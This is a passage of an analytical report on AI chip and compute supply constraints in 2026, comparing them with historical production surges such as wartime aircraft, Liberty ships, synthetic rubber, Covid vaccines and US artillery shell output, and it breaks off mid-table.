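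A shortage of ordinary memory further reduced the supply of compute just as demand was rising. AI servers need this memory as well as HBM, and in the first quarter of 2026 contract prices were heading for about four times their year-earlier level for LPDDR5 and about five times for DDR5. To protect their margins, server makers raised their prices by much more than their own costs had risen. Some operators then delayed or abandoned deployments because they no longer expected an adequate return.

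### Why the price indices disagree

Rents were still rising in October. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data from the price tracker Ornn showing that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, uses the same data but gives increases of 54%, 111% and 143%. One of the two outlets may have confused two measures. The Russian article's increases range from 9% for the old A100 to 143% for the H200, and Asianet Newsable gives the same range for how far rents exceeded what normal depreciation would predict.

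Silicon Data, another price tracker, also reported that the H100's hourly rent rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in August, according to 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*. Nebius, which rents out AI chips, raised its hourly list price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

| H100 price | Earlier | Later | Change |
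|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, one-year contract | $1.70 (Oct 2025) | $2.40 (Apr 2026) | +41% |
| SemiAnalysis, composite index | $2.84 (Oct 2025) | $2.80 (Mar 2026) | −1% |
| Silicon Data | just under $2 (Jan 2026) | nearly $3 (Aug 2026) | about +50% |
| Ornn | January 2026 | October 2026 | +35% or +54% |
| Nebius list price | $3.85 (Sep 2026) | $4.50 (Oct 2026) | +17% |

The price measures differ most for the first quarter of 2026. Contract prices rose by about a third between January and March, SemiAnalysis's composite index hardly moved, and Ornn's H100 price fell to about 23% below its January level.

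Part of the explanation is that providers of on-demand rental, which customers buy by the hour with no commitment, usually set a fixed price and change it only occasionally. When demand rises, the machines fill up before prices rise. The typical on-demand price of an H100 was $2.20–3.00 an hour from October to January, and in February on-demand capacity was sold out. An index of posted prices would have stayed flat throughout, even though customers could no longer rent anything at those prices.

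SemiAnalysis's composite index combines posted prices with the contract survey. It gives the largest cloud companies more weight than smaller providers, rejects jumps that look implausible, and blends in each new survey result gradually. These rules prevent errors from distorting the index, but they also make it slow to reflect a real shock.

An index can also move when the set of listings changes. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the median posted price across 75 providers, using the listings available each month. Suppose five providers charge $2, $2, $2, $4 and $4, so the median is $2. If two of the $2 providers sell out and remove their listings, the median rises to $4 even though no provider has changed its price.

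Rental prices also depend on contract length and region. In China in October, one provider quoted 84,000 yuan a month for an H100 server on a five-year contract, while another quoted 87,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. An index that mixes contracts of different lengths will move when customers switch between them.

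None of this fully explains the fall in Ornn's prices. Tunguz (2026), an investor who follows them, notes that the B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. Silicon Data's price for the same chip was already just under $5 in January. Spot prices cover leftover capacity, and in such a small market a few deals can move the price a long way. The one-year contract price and the share of providers with anything left to rent are probably better measures of a shock.

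Most customers don't pay more immediately when prices rise, whichever index is right. Those who signed fixed-price contracts in 2024 or 2025 were paying less than the spot price by August and will face the higher rates only when they renew.

### How much is left to take from phones and PCs

When factories are full, AI companies can still get more chips by diverting wafers and memory from other products. The room for this depends on how much of an input they already use. If AI takes a share s of an input, moving all the rest to AI can increase AI's supply of it by at most:

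(1 − s)/s

| Input | AI share | Most that diversion could add |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers (3 and 5 nm), 2025 | about 12% | about 730% |
| CoWoS and HBM, 2025 | over 90% | under 11% |
| 3 nm wafers, 2026 | just under 60% | about 67% |
| 3 nm wafers, 2027 (forecast) | 86% | about 16% |

The right-hand column is calculated from Epoch AI's estimated shares for 2025 and Chiam and colleagues' estimates for the later years. The 2025 figures count only the AI chips of the four largest designers, while the 2026 and 2027 figures also include the other processors and networking chips in AI servers. The decline is therefore a little less steep than it looks, but by 2027 little capacity will be left to divert on the 3-nanometre lines.

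Diverting all 3-nanometre smartphone wafers to AI is unrealistic, since it would end production of new phones that use 3-nanometre chips. Chiam and colleagues calculate that smartphones will use about 437,000 of these wafers in 2026. Moving 5% of them to AI would yield about 300,000 more of Google's TPUv7 chips, and moving 25% would yield about 1.5 million. At 2.3 H100e per chip, that is about 0.7 million and 3.5 million H100e. Additions in 2026 are on course to be about 33 million H100e, so moving even a quarter of the phone wafers would increase the AI compute added that year by only about a tenth. The extra chips would also need packaging and HBM.

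TSMC decides who gets its wafers mainly by negotiation. On its July call, Wei ruled out suddenly charging four or five times as much, because customers could not survive it. Memory makers have let prices rise much further, which indirectly diverts supply. Higher memory prices make phones and PCs more expensive, so people buy fewer of them and their makers need fewer processor wafers. In March, phone companies were still placing orders for slight growth, while Chiam and colleagues saw signs of a fall of more than 10%. In June, Wei told reporters that PC makers might cope by using less memory and downgrading their machines (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

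But a moderate fall in consumer sales frees little capacity for HBM. By Chiam and colleagues' figures, the wafers freed by a 10% drop in shipments would yield enough HBM to meet only about a tenth of 2026 demand. Memory makers had probably already planned for a drop of this size.

TSMC's accounts suggest that it expanded its AI business mostly through higher output and more valuable chips, rather than by diverting capacity from smartphone chips. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, its total revenue rose from $35.9 billion to $40.2 billion. Revenue from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, grew by 20%, or about $4.4 billion. Smartphone revenue fell by 4%, or about $0.4 billion, which is less than a tenth of that gain. These figures are only a rough guide to diversion, because revenue depends on prices as well as wafers, and phone sales vary with the season.

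### The bullwhip effect

Swings in orders can grow as they pass up a supply chain, so a rise in demand can look much larger to a supplier several steps away from the final customer. This is called the bullwhip effect, and it can happen even if every company in the chain is honest and behaves sensibly.

Suppose that a server maker, a chip designer and a foundry each keep one month's sales in stock, and that deliveries are immediate. Customers then increase their purchases from 100 units a month to 110. When its sales rise, each company orders enough to replace what it sold and to raise its stock to match its new monthly sales.

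| Month | Customers buy | Server maker orders | Chip designer orders | Foundry orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 180 |
| 2 | 110 | 110 | 100 | 60 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 120 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

In the first month, the server maker sells 110 units and adds 10 to its stock, so it orders 120. The chip designer now sells 120 and adds 20 to its stock, so it orders 140. The foundry sells 140 and adds 40 to its stock, so it orders 180 units' worth of materials. A month later all three have enough stock, and the foundry's orders fall to 60. Orders to the foundry's supplier therefore rise by 80% and then slump, although final demand rose only once, by 10%, and stayed there.

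Shortages make these swings worse because buyers start to order more than they need. Suppose customers need 100 chips, but the factory can make only 80 and so fills 80% of each order. Next time they order 125, hoping to receive 100, but since they all do this, the factory can fill only 64% of each order. If they inflate their orders again to make up for that, they will order 156. Orders have then risen by more than half, though customers still need only 100 chips. Once supply catches up, the excess orders disappear, as happened after the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022.

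### TSMC's equipment estimate

TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, Cliff Hou, said at an industry conference in September 2026 that the company had raised its estimate of how many chipmaking tools it would need to buy to meet customers' demand that year. The estimate rose to 1.5 times its end-of-2025 level within a quarter and to 1.9 times by July, according to 聯合新聞網's *SEMICON／侯永清：AI需求劇增30年首見 台積電所需採購設備超預期* (2026). 박's *TSMC "AI 수요 30년간 처음"…반도체 장비 수요 1.9배로* (2026) gives 1.25 times for the first quarter but also gives 1.9 for July. Hou said he had seen nothing like it in 30 years.

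A rise of this size can come from a much smaller rise in demand for chips. A factory buys tools mainly to add capacity, so its purchases depend on how much it wants to grow. On TSMC's July call, an analyst recalled a company chart in which combined 3- and 5-nanometre capacity grew by about 25% a year. At that rate, a foundry with a capacity of 100 would buy tools for 25 more units to reach 125. If it instead needed 1.9 times as many tools, it would be adding 47.5 units to reach 147.5, which is only 18% above the original target.

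The same arithmetic makes the estimate very sensitive to double ordering. If customers had overstated their needs by 10%, the true target in this example would be about 134 instead of 147.5. The foundry would need 1.36 times its original number of tools, and about 60% of the increase would be spurious. An 18% overstatement would make the entire increase spurious.

TSMC knows that its customers' forecasts can be honest and still add up to too much demand. Wei said in July that he believes every customer, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". For example, two cloud companies may each expect to win the same AI developer as a tenant, and both may include the developer's business in their forecasts. TSMC therefore discounts the total. Its checks on customers' data centres can identify a customer with nowhere to put its chips, but they are less likely to reveal that two customers are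 building for the same tenant.

Customers also can't easily place the same order with two foundries. Wei says that a company needs about five years to choose a manufacturing process, test its design and ramp up production, so it can't quickly switch to Samsung or Intel. Tesla is one exception, as it is developing two of its AI chips with both Samsung and TSMC. Duplicate orders are easier for memory, which three companies make, and easiest for rented compute. At TSMC, the greater risk is probably that customers inflate a single order.

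TSMC's budget has grown much less than its tool estimate. The midpoint of its planned capital spending for 2026 rose by about 15% between January and July, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months*. If tools made up half of the original budget, buying 90% more of them at the same prices would have raised the budget by 45%. Wei said that part of the 15% was inflation in tool prices, which widens the gap.

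There are several possible explanations. TSMC may pay for many of the tools after 2026, when they arrive. The extra tools may be relatively cheap, such as the testers that Wei says are in short supply. Or TSMC may have estimated how many tools it would need to satisfy every customer, without committing to buy them all. Purchases approved by TSMC's board would be better evidence of future production, and SemiWiki, an industry website, considers them much better.

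No public data separate real from duplicate demand, so any figure for double ordering is a guess. Much of the demand seems to be real, since rents on old chips were still climbing in October, after months of record deliveries of new ones. But orders can be inflated even in a real shortage, and a 10% overstatement would be hard to detect. A toolmaker that doubled its factories based on TSMC's estimate would be taking a considerable risk.

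### What rose within six months

The 2026 figures don't support the common view that the supply of AI chips is fixed in the short run, if "fixed" means that output stays the same for six months.

| Measure | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom's TPU shipments, number of chips | +65% | Q2 to Q3 2026 |
| Broadcom's TPU shipments, computing power | about +100% | Q2 to Q3 2026 |
| TSMC's revenue | +26% | Q1 to Q3 2026 (midpoint of forecast) |
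| TSMC's 3 nm wafer capacity (reported) | +23–35% | early 2026 to Q2 2026 |

The TPU figures are from Epoch AI. Broadcom delivered about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter. The first two rows differ because of the switch to a more powerful model.

However, most of this growth was already planned. In March, Chiam and colleagues expected a huge increase in TPU shipments during the year, and the dies in a chip that shipped in July had entered production by about March. Comparing output with its existing trend is a fairer test. If additions of compute grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, they grow by 58% every six months even without a shock. Epoch AI's data, in which Nvidia's figures run to July 2026, show no acceleration beyond this. In 2023, by comparison, additions grew at a rate equivalent to about 145% every six months.

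Supply in 2026 is therefore better described as tied to its existing plan. There were no idle lines like the 5-nanometre ones of 2023, and diversion could add only a little. Supply may still rise later, because chips from the higher orders placed in February and March would have reached customers in the summer at the earliest, and only where a factory had room to make them.

Construction did increase quickly. TSMC used to build four or five factories at a time, and by September it had nearly 20 under way. TrendForce's *TSMC Equipment Demand Reportedly Jumps 90% in Just Over Half a Year* (2026) reports 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad. (Another report of the same talk gives 17 in Taiwan, which doesn't fit the total.) The new factories won't add to wafer output until they are finished and equipped.

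More money can speed this up only so far. Hou said that construction workers are scarce in Taiwan and Arizona and that toolmakers cannot double their output immediately, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI需求半年翻近倍 台積電侯永清：建廠速度提升5倍仍追不上*. Wei said in June that the toolmakers blame shortages of components from their own suppliers.

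## What wartime and pandemic production surges show

In an emergency, governments and companies can raise production much faster than they do in an ordinary boom. The usual example is the American war economy of the 1940s. *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, an opinion essay in Hamiltonian Journal, compares the race to build advanced AI with the mobilisation of 1940 and calls the two crises "identical in structure". The comparison works well for some parts of the AI supply chain but mostly fails for advanced chip factories.

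### Running harder, converting and building

A surge is a fast rise in output above the planned rate. The quickest way to get one is to increase output at existing plants by adding shifts, working weekends and reducing waste. Companies can also convert plants that make something else, or build new plants.

How much they can gain by running harder depends on how busy the plants already are. If a plant uses a share u of its capacity, running it flat out raises output by at most:

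1/u − 1

Most American aircraft plants worked little more than one shift in 1938, and together they built fewer than 4,000 planes. Military planners thought the plants could make 15,000 a year, about 275% more. According to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, in the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, that estimate was too optimistic because military planes were usually much heavier than civilian ones. The possible rise is capacity divided by current output, minus one, so it is zero for a line that is already full. For TSMC's 5-nanometre output in mid-2023, it was 43% or more.

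The official history also gives average times for the other two methods.

| Project | Average time to full production |
|---|---|
| New aircraft assembly plant | 31 months |
| Switching a plant to a different aircraft | 28 months |
| New aircraft-engine plant | 23 months |
| Converting a car-engine plant to aircraft engines | about 23 months |
| Expanding a plant already in production | 21 months |

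A new assembly plant took 18 months to deliver its first acceptable plane and another 13 to reach full output. TSMC needs three to five years for a new fab, which is longer but roughly comparable.

Converting a plant was usually faster than building one, but for engines it saved almost no time, because making the special machinery for a converted plant took about as long as putting up a new factory. Plants usually kept producing the old model for much of the 28 months it took to switch to a different aircraft, so they lost less than 28 months of output.

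### American aircraft, 1940–1944

In May 1940, as Germany overran France, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, that was about as many as the United States had built since the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903. The country built more than that in 1943 alone, according to the official statistics in the Army Air Forces' *Aircraft and Equipment*.

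| Year | Military aircraft accepted | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 3.2 times |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 2.5 times |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 1.8 times |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 1.1 times |

The United States built 255 planes in January 1940 and 2,464 in December 1941, when it entered World War II. Monthly output peaked at 9,086 in March 1944, so increasing it about 36-fold took 50 months.

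The planes also got heavier. The total weight of military airframes rose more than 41-fold between 1940 and 1944, or about 2.5 times a year. The AI compute added each quarter has grown at about the same rate since 2024 without any emergency. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because a heavier plane needs more metal and labour, while much of the growth in compute comes from better chip designs. Measured in wafers and packages, the AI industry has grown more slowly. Still, an AI surge would have to exceed a growth rate that is already very high.

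The surge in aircraft production depended mostly on adding workers and factories. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (1944) puts employment in the industry at no more than 100,000 in January 1940 and about 2.1 million in late 1943, at least a 21-fold rise. Airframe output per employee rose less than fivefold, from 21 pounds in January 1941 to 96 in May 1944. The government provided 89% of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945.

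### Orders placed before Pearl Harbor

On the day of the Pearl Harbor attack, none of the new combat-plane factories approved since June 1940 had produced a plane. The nearly tenfold rise in monthly output up to then came mainly from older plants and their extensions, which also sustained production through the first year of the war. The industry had almost doubled its floor space during 1940 alone.

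British and French orders paid for much of this early growth. Britain took over the French orders when France fell, and by September 1940 its planned purchases exceeded 14,000 planes. The two countries' orders had also roughly quadrupled American capacity to build aircraft engines. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* estimates that British and French money brought peak production forward by as much as a year.

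The early start mattered because new assembly plants took an average of 31 months to reach full output. If the government had ordered them only after Pearl Harbor, at that pace they would have reached full output around July 1944, four months after production actually peaked. Wartime urgency might have saved some of those 31 months, but probably not most of them.

Funding alone did not get the factories started. In June 1940 Congress lowered the profit limit on aircraft contracts from 12% to 8% of cost, and manufacturers refused to sign. Seven weeks after Congress provided $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for 33. The companies also feared that the emergency would end soon and leave them with expensive, empty plants. In October Congress replaced the profit limit with a tax on excess profits and let companies write off new plants over five years instead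 of 16 to 20. Many companies and banks still thought the risk was too great, so the government built most of the new plants at its own expense and leased them to manufacturers.

### Car makers and frozen designs

The car industry converted to war production late. In December 1940 the union leader Walter Reuther proposed that car plants use their idle capacity to build 500 fighters a day. Car companies said they could convert only 10–15% of their machine tools, while unions and toolmakers said about half. No car maker wanted to give up sales while its competitors kept theirs, so most asked the government for new plants instead. The government removed that obstacle by stopping all production of passenger cars after 31 January 1942, and by June the industry had converted 66% of its machine tools.

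Conversion worked best where the products were similar. Car firms made more than half of all the aircraft-engine horsepower delivered between 1940 and 1945. But their car plants didn't have the floor space or ceiling height to assemble large numbers of aircraft. Ford, the car firm that was most successful at assembling aircraft, did so in a huge new factory at Willow Run, Michigan, which it planned with the government in late 1940. The factory delivered 24 complete B-24 bombers in 1942, 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944.

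Mass production also needs a stable design, and the war kept changing what the air force wanted. Reuther's plan would have produced huge numbers of fighters, but by late 1940 bombers were scarcer. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* finds that the air force could never freeze a model for more than a short time. Factories therefore built standard versions, which separate modification centres then altered. The air force sponsored 19 of these centres, at a cost of more than $75 million.

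By the end of 1942, factory space was no longer the main limit on aircraft production, but deliveries still ran behind schedule because of poor management and shortages of materials and labour. One new factory in New Orleans cost more than $23 million and delivered two planes before the war ended.

### Liberty ships and Wright's law

In four years, 16 American shipyards built 2,580 Liberty ships, simple cargo vessels with one standard design. Workers assembled large sections away from the water, then lifted them onto the hull with cranes. Calship in Los Angeles, one of the largest yards, was still under construction when it began its first ship in May 1941. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn*, used the yard's records to follow each ship. The first took 273 days to build, the last took 48, and the fastest took 31.

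A shipyard can raise output without adding space by building each ship faster. By Little's law, a yard with room to build 16 ships at once would finish about 21 a year if each took 273 days and about 122 a year if each took 48 days.

Shipyards are a classic example of Wright's law, which holds that the cost of a unit falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output doubles:

C(n) = C(1) × n⁻ᵇ

Here C(n) is the cost of the nth unit, and each doubling saves a share of 1 − 2⁻ᵇ. Calship's first Liberty ship took 1,735,000 hours of labour and its 336th took 475,000. That gives:

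b = ln(1,735 ÷ 475) ÷ ln 336 ≈ 0.22

Each doubling therefore saved about 14% of the labour. Searle's 1945 estimates for individual yards, which Thompson cites, range from 12% to 24%. The dollar cost fell much less, by about 4% per doubling, from $3.8 million for the first ship to $2.7 million for the last.

The formula describes the fall but doesn't explain it. Thompson found that about two-thirds of Calship's investment came after the approvals for its original yard, so later crews had bigger cranes and more welding equipment as well as more experience. Cumulative investment and cumulative output rose so closely together (their logarithms had a correlation of 0.91) that researchers without investment data could easily mistake the effect of one for that of the other. In the 1997 draft, learning explained almost none of the fall once investment was included. The published version, *How Much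 Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn* (Thompson 2001), makes the weaker claim that including the investment data changes estimates of learning and that some of the gain came from lower quality.

The loss of quality was serious. Of Calship's 306 standard Liberty ships, 63 later developed fractures, and 19 of those fractures sank or endangered a ship. For ships begun before May 1943, the estimated risk of fracture rose from almost zero to nearly a third as direct labour per ship fell from 1.25 million hours to 350,000. Design changes later cut the risk to about a tenth for the same amount of labour. Some welders on bonus pay had filled joints with scrap metal and welded over it. In early 1942 the agency that coordinated safety inspections had told shipyards that finishing ships early mattered more than full durability.

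Wright's law, which links productivity gains to each doubling of cumulative output, would probably add little to a surge in AI chips. Calship's cumulative output doubled with its second ship and had doubled more than eight times by its 336th. The largest AI chip designers had shipped about 20 million chips by the end of 2025, so the next doubling would take another 20 million. A new chip design or manufacturing process can start its own, steeper learning curve, but a company that introduces one during a crisis also has to accept low output at first.

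### Did the war make factories more productive?

Even without Thompson's objection, a link between experience and productivity would not show which caused the other. The military gave more orders to plants that it expected to deliver quickly, so productive plants would have gained more experience even if experience did not raise productivity.

Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, tried to avoid this problem with monthly data on 61 American aircraft plants. The course of the war, rather than the efficiency of any one factory, usually determined whether the military needed more bombers and fewer fighters, so Ilzetzki used output of the same broad type of aircraft at all other plants to isolate changes in demand. An extra 1% of demand raised productivity in the average plant by about a third of 1%. If that held for large changes, doubling demand would raise productivity by only about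 26%, and the plant would need some 59% more labour and capital to fill the orders.

Productivity grew 60–100% more in wartime aircraft plants that were already running close to capacity. These plants switched from custom work to production lines, subcontracted more and did more to reduce absenteeism. This is the best evidence that a factory can still increase output when it seems to be at capacity. However, many of these plants had been building planes almost by hand, so they had a lot of room to improve.

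American manufacturing as a whole seems to have become less productive during the Second World War. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) estimates that total factor productivity, or output relative to labour and capital combined, fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944, about 11% in total. *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, also by Field, attributes this mainly to the sudden change in what factories had to make. Most of what manufacturers learned applied only to particular weapons, which the country soon stopped making.

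The two findings are compatible. A bomber plant can become more efficient every month while the national average falls because millions of workers have moved into unfamiliar jobs. The first output from plants converted during a surge is therefore likely to be expensive and slow.

The German case also suggests that early decisions mattered. In *“Armament miracle” during World War II*, Scherner and Streb examined the audits of six firms, including aircraft producers. They found steady growth rather than the production "miracle" after 1941 that is usually credited to Albert Speer, the armaments minister. They attribute this growth to learning, growing capacity and two earlier government decisions: replacing cost-plus contracts with fixed prices in 1937 and limiting producers to a few types of aircraft in 1938. Fixed prices can't have been essential to a surge, though, because most American aircraft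 contracts paid the maker's costs plus a fixed fee.

### Synthetic rubber

By April 1942 Japan had cut off almost all of America's natural rubber supply. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* notes that many people had foreseen the danger. The country could have stockpiled rubber, grown guayule (a rubber-bearing shrub) or made synthetic rubber, but it had not done enough by then to prevent a shortage that hurt both productivity and military strength.

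The U.S. government paid roughly $700 million for about 50 plants, and rubber and oil companies agreed to share patents and technical information. Annual output of synthetic rubber rose from under 10,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944. Chemists already knew how to make it, and the country had plenty of the oil and alcohol used as raw materials. Even with these advantages, replacing the lost natural rubber took about two years.

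### Vaccines, ventilators and masks

Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines, started in May 2020 with no output and a target of 300 million doses. The government paid for factories, materials and doses during the clinical trials, so building the factories and testing the vaccines took only as long as the slower of the two. Pfizer paid for its own development, but the government promised it $1.95 billion for its first 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine.

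Regulators authorised two vaccines in December 2020. Companies had released about 64 million doses by the end of January, and deliveries in the United States passed 300 million about a year after the programme began. The government committed well over $10 billion, including money for vaccines that arrived late or never reached the American market. Speed led to mistakes here too, as when a contractor's plant in Baltimore spoiled about 15 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in early 2021 by contaminating them with material from another vaccine.

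Ventilators were a smaller task. In April 2020 General Motors accepted a $489 million contract under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government put its own orders first, to build 30,000 ventilators at about $16,300 each. GM had never made ventilators, but its partner Ventec had a working product, which the two companies simplified. GM converted an electronics plant in Indiana and finished the order in about five months. By then hospitals needed far fewer ventilators, and many went into storage.

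In early 2020, 3M roughly doubled its worldwide output of N95 masks within about two months, to nearly 100 million a month. It could expand that quickly because it had kept spare production capacity since the SARS outbreak of 2003.

The figures for rubber and the pandemic are rounded, and some come from company or contract announcements, so they are less reliable than the aircraft and shipyard records.

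| Case | Start | Later level | Time between | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft | 255 a month | 9,086 a month | 50 months | $3.84 billion for plants |
| Liberty ships at Calship | 273 days per ship | 31 days (record) | 16 months | $3.8 million for the first ship, $2.7 million for the last |
| Synthetic rubber | under 10,000 tons a year | over 700,000 tons a year | about 3 years | about $700 million for plants |
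| Covid-19 vaccines | none | 300 million doses in total | about 12 months | well over $10 billion |
| GM ventilators | none | 30,000 in total | about 5 months | $489 million |

### Can other factories make AI chips?

No company outside the chip industry has a factory that could make advanced wafers or HBM. TSMC and the memory makers can convert lines from other products, but their room to do so is shrinking.

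Sharing chip designs would help less than sharing aircraft designs did in the Second World War, when Boeing let two other companies build its B-17 bomber under licence. A chip design is tied to one foundry's process, so its owner can't quickly move it to another company's factory.

Converting existing factories looks more promising at the ends of the supply chain. Older chip factories can make interposers for packaging, though not at short notice. Ordinary manufacturers could also switch to making server racks, cooling equipment and electrical parts, which are closer to what they already make, as aircraft engines were for car makers.

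### Can the design be simpler?

A chip company could keep making an older design instead of introducing a new one, which would avoid a slow start and longer tests. Whether this gives more compute depends on which input is scarcest. The HBM in 100 of Nvidia's Rubin chips would be enough for 150 of the original Blackwells, so if HBM is the bottleneck, a Rubin has to do at least 1.5 times as much work as a Blackwell to provide as much total compute. If testing is the bottleneck and a Rubin takes twice as long to test, it has to do at least twice as much work.

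Older chips tend to need more electricity for the same work, which is usually a reason to switch to the newer one. Freezing the design is therefore most useful in the first months, when factories would still be producing a new chip slowly.

Factories can put the same processor into different packages, as Nvidia did with the H100 and H200, but they can't rework a finished processor the way the wartime modification centres reworked planes.

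### Is there idle plant and labour?

This was largely true for aircraft in 1940 and for TSMC's 5-nanometre lines in 2023, but it is not true of advanced wafers, packaging or HBM in 2026. Fabs normally run day and night, so they can't add a second or third shift as aircraft plants did. They are also among the most automated factories in the world, so another large one-off gain from switching to mass production is unlikely.

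The busy plants Ilzetzki studied suggest that a full fab may still be able to increase its output. TSMC could do this through better yields (the share of chips that work), faster testing or less downtime. But a gain of 10 or 20% would be small compared with the existing 150% annual growth in AI compute additions.

Labour was scarce during the war too. By late 1941 the United States was close to full employment, but aircraft plants kept hiring by drawing workers from other jobs. Builders of data centres and fabs could fill many construction jobs the same way if they paid enough or the government stopped other projects. Installation is probably the part of the AI supply chain most like the aircraft industry of 1940, since much of it is still manual work that companies can reorganise. CoreWeave's faster installation in 2025 is a small example of this.

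### Can something else replace a scarce input?

Electricity is the easiest input to replace. A company that can't get a grid connection can sometimes install gas turbines. Hamiltonian Journal's essay cites waits of up to seven years for a connection in some places, so turbines could save years, although they have waiting lists too.

Packaging has partial substitutes, such as Intel's EMIB-T, but chip designers have to adapt their products to use them. HBM and EUV machines have no ready substitute for current designs. Chemists knew how to make synthetic rubber, but there is no comparable method for EUV that another company could simply scale up.

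### Who takes the risk?

The war economy and Operation Warp Speed both relied on guaranteed purchases. Guarantees could still matter for AI chips, even though buyers already spend heavily, because TSMC has to consider what happens to its fabs if the boom ends. American aircraft companies had the same worry in 1940, and it delayed contracts for months.

Private firms ran America's wartime aircraft plants, but by the end of 1944 the government owned about 55% of the facilities that supplied the air force. The ownership figure conflicts with the essay's claim that the private sector kept its ownership and autonomy in America's past partnerships. If TSMC and the memory makers are as reluctant as the wartime firms were to build for an emergency that may not last, buyers or governments would have to carry a similar share of the risk.

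They would also have to do so early. The nearly 20 factories that TSMC had under construction in September 2026 are the nearest AI equivalent of the British and French orders. Those factories would help most in a crisis that came after they opened, but customers are already counting on much of their output for ordinary growth.

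## What refilling weapons stocks shows

Replenishment means refilling a depleted stock while current demand continues. Factories first have to cover what users consume each year, and only the remaining output adds to the stock. In a surge, by contrast, any output above the planned rate counts as a gain.

The United States has been trying to refill its stocks of artillery shells since it began sending them to Ukraine in 2022, and its stocks of several missiles since its war with Iran began in February 2026. Like chipmakers today, and unlike car firms in 1942, the manufacturers have had to expand within a peacetime economy. *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Loidolt, 2025), a National Defense University study, compares how four kinds of missile fared after 2022.

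### The refill formula

If output and use both stay constant, then:

refill time = shortfall ÷ (output − current use)

Suppose an army is 1,200 missiles short. Factories make 600 a year, and training, exports and fighting take 200 of them. The stock gains 400 a year and is full again after three years. If use rises to 500 a year, the stock gains only 100, and refilling takes 12 years at the same output. Raising output by a sixth, to 700, would then halve the wait to six years. If use equals or exceeds output, the stock never refills.

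The formula assumes that any extra output is available at once. In practice a new order can take years to arrive, and until then the stock refills at the old rate.

### Artillery shells since 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine, the US Army was making about 14,000 rounds a month of 155 mm ammunition, the standard NATO howitzer calibre. The fullest account of its attempt to make more is the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026), published in July. More than 3.6 million rounds left the stock in about four years, according to the report's figures, quoted in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026). Ukraine received most of these rounds, the Army fired about 111,000 in training and tests, and foreign customers bought nearly 218,000.

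That is about 75,000 rounds a month, five times what the factories made at the start. Refilling was impossible while donations continued at that pace. Without donations, training and foreign sales would take only about 7,000 a month, and the formula gives these times for replacing 3.6 million rounds:

| Monthly output | Refill time |
|---|---|
| 14,000 | about 42 years |
| 36,000 | about 10 years |
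| 71,000 | under 5 years |
| 100,000 | just over 3 years |

These are upper limits, since shells made after 2022 have already replaced part of the loss and the Army may not want to replace all of it. They still show why the Army set such a high production target. Raising output sevenfold shortens the wait about thirteenfold, because only shells left over after current use can refill stocks, and current use takes half of the smaller output but only 7% of the larger.

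According to The Defense Post's *US Army Q4 Plan to Produce 100,000 Artillery Shells Delayed*, the Army announced a series of rising targets for artillery shell production in early 2024 and missed all of them.

| Date | Monthly target | Monthly output |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | – | 14,000–14,500 |
| October 2024 | 60,000 | about 40,000 |
| April 2025 | 75,000 | about 40,000 |
| October 2025 | 100,000 | – |
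| March 2026 | – | 36,000 |
| Mid-2026 | 100,000 (new date) | 36,000 |

Officials repeatedly expected a short delay. In June 2025 the general in charge thought the Army would miss the October date by only a few months, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025). A month later an Army spokesman moved the date to the spring or middle of 2026, although output had been stuck at 40,000 shells a month for nearly a year, according to Minadeo's *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (2025). In July 2026 the Army confirmed that it was still making 36,000 a month, according to *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję. Produkcja 155 mm wciąż daleko od celu* on the Polish defence site Portal Obronny. It is unclear whether output fell from 40,000 or whether the Army and the inspectors counted differently.

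Lack of money doesn't seem to explain the delay. By September 2024 the United States had invested $5.3 billion in expanding its production of several munitions, including these shells, according to a Pentagon statement that Loidolt cites.

### Metal parts, explosives and loading

One plant forges a shell's steel body, and a second fills it with explosive, assembles it and packs it. Other plants make the fuze and the propellant charge. Military Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (2026) reports that the inspectors identified the steel bodies as "the limiting factor" for reaching 100,000 rounds a month. Four plants make the bodies, and Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the figures for each.

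| Plant | Planned per month | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
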